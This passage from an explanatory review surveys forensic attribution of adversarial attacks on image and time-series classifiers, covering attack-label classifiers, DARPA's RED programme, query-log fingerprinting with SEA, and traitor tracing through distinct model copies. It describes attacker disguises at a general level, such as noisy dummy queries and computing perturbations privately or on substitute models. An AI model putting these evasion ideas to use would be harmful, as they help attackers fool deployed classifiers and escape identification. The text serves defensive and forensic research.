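| Label −1, after an L1 attack that raises the reliable value by 2 | +1 | −0.02 |

The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution. If both cases are equally common, no classifier can identify the attack or the correct label better than by guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove that with these bounds, every classifier, including a two-stage system like PROTECTOR, has an average error of at least 50% over the two kinds of attack. The trade-off that Maini and colleagues prove therefore cannot protect a system for all data and all bounds.

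The true perturbations in this example are easy to tell apart, since one consists of 10,000 tiny changes and the other of a single large one, but only someone with the original input can see them. High accuracy on true perturbations therefore does not guarantee that the attacked input contains enough information to name the attack.

An attacker can also combine types of perturbation so that no single label fits. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who split the allowed perturbation between two types. For linear classifiers, mixing perturbations under two norms is no more effective than choosing the better of the two for each input, and results were similar for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. However, combining an L∞ perturbation with a small rotation or shift of the image can be more effective than using either alone, so an attacker can make the attack stronger while also making it harder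 to label.

Disguising the attack probably hinders the attacker even less in an investigation. In PROTECTOR, a wrong label sends the image to another defended classifier, which the attacker also has to fool. An investigator usually examines an image after it has fooled the victim model, and a wrong label does not undo that success. The attacker still has to fit the attack and its disguise into one perturbation, but there may be plenty of room for both if the victim model is undefended.

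### A checklist for a reported accuracy

1. **Classes:** How many are there, how similar are they, and what would guessing score?
2. **Input:** Did the classifier receive the true perturbation, or only information that a defender would have?
3. **Data split:** Did all versions of a photograph stay in either the training set or the test set?
4. **Victim model:** Did the test include an architecture that was absent from training?
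5. **Unknown attacks:** Can the classifier abstain, and how often does it abstain on attacks it should know?
6. **Clean images:** At a realistic ratio of clean to attacked images, what share of its attack labels are correct?
7. **Processing:** Did the researchers resize and compress the images after the attack, and check that they still fooled the victim model?
8. **Disguise:** Did someone who knew how the classifier works make a serious attempt to fool it?

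## What an attack label is worth to an investigator

Researchers began trying to identify attacks that had already succeeded because they did not expect defences to stop every attack. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, argue that current defences reduce the threat but are far from eliminating it. They hope that tracing attacks will help investigators and discourage attackers. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, also adopt the investigator's perspective because defences are imperfect.

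Investigators also have an advantage in timing. A defence has to work when the attack arrives, and attackers can study it beforehand. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2023) point out in *SEA* that an investigator can keep trying new methods on evidence the attacker can no longer change. A better classifier could re-examine a saved image years later. This helps only if the image contains the answer, and it may not. Choi and colleagues proved that, for linear models, different attackers can produce the same attack.

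### DARPA's search for attack toolchains

The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded part of this work. In a notice dated 10 July 2020, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)*, the agency announced an effort to recover the "toolchains" (the tools and processes an attacker used) behind adversarial attacks, falsified media and other deceptions. DARPA claimed only that recovering a toolchain "may aid in identifying an adversary".

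The first phase of DARPA's program was to produce algorithms for identifying toolchains, and the second was to build searchable databases of them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA ultimately wanted techniques that need little prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks and group related attacks automatically. The 17-class classifier falls well short of these goals, since it was trained on at least 5,750 examples per class.

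DARPA also hoped to judge an attacker's skill. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, the agency reasoned that a slightly modified public tool would suggest someone capable of modifying tools, while an attack unrelated to any known tool might come from a highly skilled group with significant resources.

It is unclear how RED ended or whether anyone built the planned databases. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office dated 9 May, names Bruce Draper as project lead and still describes the databases as a goal. DARPA's *RED*, the agency's summary of the programme, gives no end date or results, and there seems to be no public closing report. The programme did produce research papers. Yao and colleagues credit RED with supporting their work on victim models, in a version of their paper finished in February 2024 or later.

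There may also have been few real attacks to put in such a database. DARPA (2025) stated in March 2025, in slides for SABER, a later programme for testing the security of battlefield AI, that adversarial AI attacks had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings.

### The argument from cyber attribution

Dotter and colleagues argue for attack labels by analogy with how analysts trace ordinary hacking. Two of the main clues are malware and tradecraft (a group's habitual way of working), because groups tend to reuse tactics and tools, and their attacks can contain identifying traces. If people who attack machine-learning systems also have favourite algorithms, models and settings, an attack classifier could reveal those preferences. Naming the culprits could then lead to sanctions or prosecution, which might deter others. Dotter and colleagues cite the European Union's 2020 decisions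 on sanctions for cyberattacks.

The researchers present the attack label as one clue among several, to be combined with evidence about the attacker's intent and infrastructure. This is sensible because a perturbation gives an investigator much less to work with than malware does. A large piece of malware reflects thousands of choices by its programmers and may contain server addresses or fragments of reused code. With an attack such as FGSM, the investigator sees only the output of a one-line formula.

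Inferring an attacker's skill from the attack is also risky. Dotter and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Guitton and Korzak, who argue that a cyberattack's sophistication does not necessarily indicate who was responsible. A skilled group may use ordinary PGD because it works, and an unskilled attacker can download the code for a new attack on the day a researcher publishes it.

### From the perturbation to the culprit

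To get from an image to the people responsible, an investigator has to answer four questions, and the experiments mostly address only the first.

| Question | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Which algorithm computed the perturbation? | Attack classifiers such as Nicholson and Emanuele's |
| Which software ran the algorithm? | Gao and colleagues found differences between two libraries in records of queries to the victim model |
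| Who ran the software? | Account records and seized computers could help, as could a traceable copy of the victim model |
| Who ordered or paid for the attack? | Witnesses, messages and payments |

Even a perfectly accurate attack label rules out few suspects, because FGSM and PGD are standard attacks in public software libraries that anyone can download. Dotter and colleagues ran their attacks with one such library, CleverHans, and left for future work whether a classifier could tell libraries apart. Differences in default settings, such as PGD's starting point, might make that possible, but everyone who uses a library without changing its defaults has the same settings.

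The model used to compute the perturbation could be another clue to who ran the attack, if a group always computes its attacks on the same model. Dotter and colleagues expect this clue to fail when an attacker computes a perturbation on several models at once, because the perturbation would then contain a mixture of the models' traces.

### How much a label changes a suspicion

The value of a label depends on how much more often the suspect uses that attack than everyone else does. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that a certain group carried out an attack. The group uses PGD in 90% of its attacks, and the other possible culprits use it in 60% of theirs. In 1,000 such cases, the group is responsible for 100, including 90 with PGD, and others are responsible for 900, including 540 with PGD. If the investigator knows for certain that the attack was PGD, the probability that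 the group is responsible rises to

90 / (90 + 540) = 14.3%

The next table repeats the calculation for a less reliable classifier and for a rarer clue, such as an unusual setting that appears in 30% of the group's attacks but 1% of other people's. The less reliable classifier detects the clue in 85% of the attacks that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. All the numbers are invented.

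| Evidence | Matches among the group's 100 attacks | Matches among the other 900 | Probability that the group is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, known for certain | 90 | 540 | 14.3% |
| PGD, according to the imperfect classifier | 77 | 477 | 13.9% |
| Rare setting, known for certain | 30 | 9 | 76.9% |
| Rare setting, according to the imperfect classifier | 29 | 52 | 35.7% |

Eliminating all of the classifier's mistakes would raise the probability by less than half a percentage point for a popular algorithm like PGD, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many people use it. The mistakes matter much more for the rare setting, where about 45 of the 52 matches among other attackers are false alarms.

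The most informative features would therefore be rare ones that a classifier almost never reports by mistake. Candidates include an unusual bound such as 5/255, an unusual step size, a custom loss function or a programming error. Current methods may be too imprecise to detect some of these. Guo and colleagues' multi-task network had a typical error of almost 7 brightness levels on ImageNet, so it could not reliably identify a bound of 5/255.

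Attackers also have a reason to copy a rare feature. If others learned about the setting and used it in 10% of their attacks, 90 of the 900 would match, and even knowing the setting for certain would raise the suspicion only to 25%. A database of signatures would help defenders link incidents, but if it were public or leaked, attackers could use it to learn what to imitate.

Whether seeing the same attack repeatedly helps depends on how culprits choose their algorithms. Suppose one culprit carried out ten attacks, all with PGD. If every possible culprit chose an algorithm afresh each time, at the rates above, the probability that the suspect group was responsible would rise to 87%. If instead 60% of the other possible culprits always used PGD and the rest never did, the probability would fall to 6%, because the suspect group, which uses PGD 90% of the time, would produce ten PGD attacks in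 a row only 35% of the time.

An investigator would need records of past attacks with known culprits to choose between these assumptions, or even to estimate the 90% and 60% figures. If real adversarial attacks are as rare as DARPA's 2025 slides suggest, almost no such records exist.

### Evidence in the query log

Black-box attacks can provide more evidence than the final image, because the attacker may have to query the victim model hundreds or thousands of times. SEA, the system that Gao and colleagues built, uses these queries:

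1. Search the stored queries for those related to the adversarial example.
2. Subtract each query from the next to find what the attacker changed at each step.
3. Identify the procedure behind each change, such as adding random noise or searching along a line.
4. Record how often each procedure follows each other one. The resulting small table of probabilities is the attack's fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier attacks.

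SEA uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states, here the attack's procedures, from their visible effects. It needs far less data than an image classifier. Given one recorded incident of each of 11 attack variants, it recognised further incidents with 91% to 93% accuracy on ImageNet and 80% to 83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9% for guessing.

The query logs also differed between software libraries. Gao and colleagues ran two black-box attacks, SignOPT and the L2 version of Square, in version 1.14 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and in another library. With ART, more than half of the queries were duplicates. The team traced the duplicates to three programming errors, and correcting these errors removed the difference between the libraries. Sending a query twice does not change the finished image, so a classifier that sees only the image could not detect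 the duplicates.

The clue identifies a public program, not a person. SEA links incidents that behave alike, and Gao and colleagues say it does not aim to identify the attacker. Linking incidents can still be useful, because an attacker who carefully hid an account or payment in one may have been careless in another.

SEA became less reliable when Gao and colleagues disguised HopSkipJump attacks by mixing in noisy dummy queries. It attributed only about 59% of the disguised attacks to HopSkipJump. With one disguised incident added to its database, SEA recognised the disguised version every time. This supports their argument that investigators can adapt after attackers do, although a new disguise would need a new entry.

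SEA also requires the victim to log the queries it receives, which takes storage and raises privacy concerns. An attacker with a copy of the victim model, or a good substitute, can compute the whole attack privately and send only the finished image, which leaves almost nothing in the log.

### Tracing a model copy

A company that sells a model can prepare for an investigation by giving every buyer a slightly different copy. If a buyer computes an adversarial example on one copy and uses it against the others, an investigator may be able to tell from the perturbation which copy it came from. Fang and colleagues give the example of someone who uses their own self-driving car to design an altered road sign that will fool other cars.

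Cryptographers call this kind of identification traitor tracing. *Sitatapatra* (2019) had already reported that adversarial examples could often be traced to the model that produced them, but that it was hard to prepare many distinguishable models. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) also proposed using deliberately different copies of a model for tracing.

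In Fang and colleagues' design, all the copies share one main classifier, C, and each has its own small extra network, a tracer Tᵢ. The output of copy i is

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

where α is a small weight. The tracer is deliberately easy to fool, so an attack tends to exploit it and pick up its characteristics. The tracers are versions of one network with the outputs in different orders. To trace an adversarial example, the seller takes each tracer's score for the wrong label and subtracts its score for the probable correct label. The copy with the largest difference is the likely source. If the differences for five copies were 0.1, −0.2, 1.3, 0 and 0.2, the seller would suspect the third buyer.

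With five copies of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method found the source more than 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The tracers barely reduced accuracy on clean images, which fell from 94.30% to 94.07% even at α = 0.15.

Five is a small number of customers, and the design limits how many there can be. Fang and colleagues require that any two tracers agree on the position of at most one output, so no two copies can have the same two classes in the same two positions. A ten-class model can therefore have at most 10 × 9 = 90 copies, and a model that recognizes 43 types of traffic sign can have at most 43 × 42 = 1,806. A carmaker that wanted a separate copy for each of a million vehicles would need a looser rule, which Fang and colleagues expect would make tracing less accurate.

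This method comes closer to identifying a person than an attack label does, because the seller knows who bought each copy. The buyer may still be innocent if someone stole or borrowed the copy. The method also assumes that buyers can only query their copies. A buyer with access to the model's internals might remove the tracer. An attacker might also compute the perturbation on an unrelated public model instead.

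Tracing copies is also a more plausible deterrent than recognising algorithms. A buyer who knows that the seller can trace the copy has a personal reason to hesitate, whereas someone using PGD shares that label with many other people. Fang and colleagues' experiments measure how accurately the seller can find the source, but whether tracing would discourage buyers is not yet known.

### Uses that do not need a culprit

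An attack label can help an investigator decide where to look next. A label such as Square or HopSkipJump suggests that the attacker sent many queries, which may still be in the victim's logs. A label such as FGSM or PGD suggests that the attacker had access to gradients. If the victim model was private, either someone leaked it or the attacker used a substitute.

Yao and colleagues' method could help an investigator tell whether an attacker used a leaked copy of a private model or a substitute. Their network predicts the activation function, filter size and share of zero weights of the model on which the attacker computed the perturbation. If these predictions don't match the private model, the attacker probably used a substitute. If they do match, a leak is possible, but many other models could have the same properties.

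The table gives accuracy for attacks on small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Guessing would score 33.3%. NES is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. The bound is 8/255 for every attack except C&W, which has none.

| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, L∞ | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| C&W, L2 | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
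| NES, L∞ | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square, L∞ | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

An investigator can learn little about the victim model from a Square perturbation, even with the original image, because the attack depends less on that model's details. Each result comes from a network trained on the same attack it was tested on, and accuracy usually fell when Yao and colleagues tested a network on a different attack. With a correct attack label, the investigator would therefore know which network to use.

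Yao and colleagues found it hard to tell which of two models an attacker had used when perturbations computed on one readily fooled the other. The two models' gradients are similar in such cases, so the perturbation has few distinctive features. The method is therefore weakest where an investigator might need it most, because an attacker who relies on a substitute model will prefer one whose perturbations also fool the victim.

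Knowing the source model can also suggest a defence. Yao and colleagues took PGD attacks that fooled a model every time and tried them on models that differed from it in up to three properties. Changing only the activation function raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 50.1%, and changing all three properties raised it to 66.3%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%. A defender could switch to such a model after an attack, though the attacker could then compute new perturbations.

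*ReLATE+* automates a similar response for time-series data, such as readings from motion sensors. After sorting an attack into one of two groups, the system applies the attacks in that group to datasets it has on record and finds the one most similar to the new data. It then looks up the three models that best resisted attack on that dataset, and trains and tests them on the new data.

When an attack affected the whole dataset, the system chose the right group 88.69% of the time on average. Always choosing the larger group would be right for four of the seven attacks, or 57%. The selected model performed within 2.02% of the best one available, and the system reduced computation by an average of 77.68%. Most of the saving probably comes from testing three models instead of all 14, which alone would cut the work by 79%. The attack label helps to choose those three, so a mistake may only produce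 a less suitable shortlist, which is much less harmful than a mistaken accusation.

Attack labels can also be useful for research. Souri and colleagues state that their methods are meant for exploring how adversarial examples differ, not for defence. After showing that a classifier could recognise the attacks, they examined which of the victim model's weights contributed most to its mistakes. Different attacks affected different parts of the network, even when the effects were averaged over thousands of images. They suggest that researchers who propose a new attack should compare its effects on the network with those of existing attacks, as well as reporting how often it succeeds.
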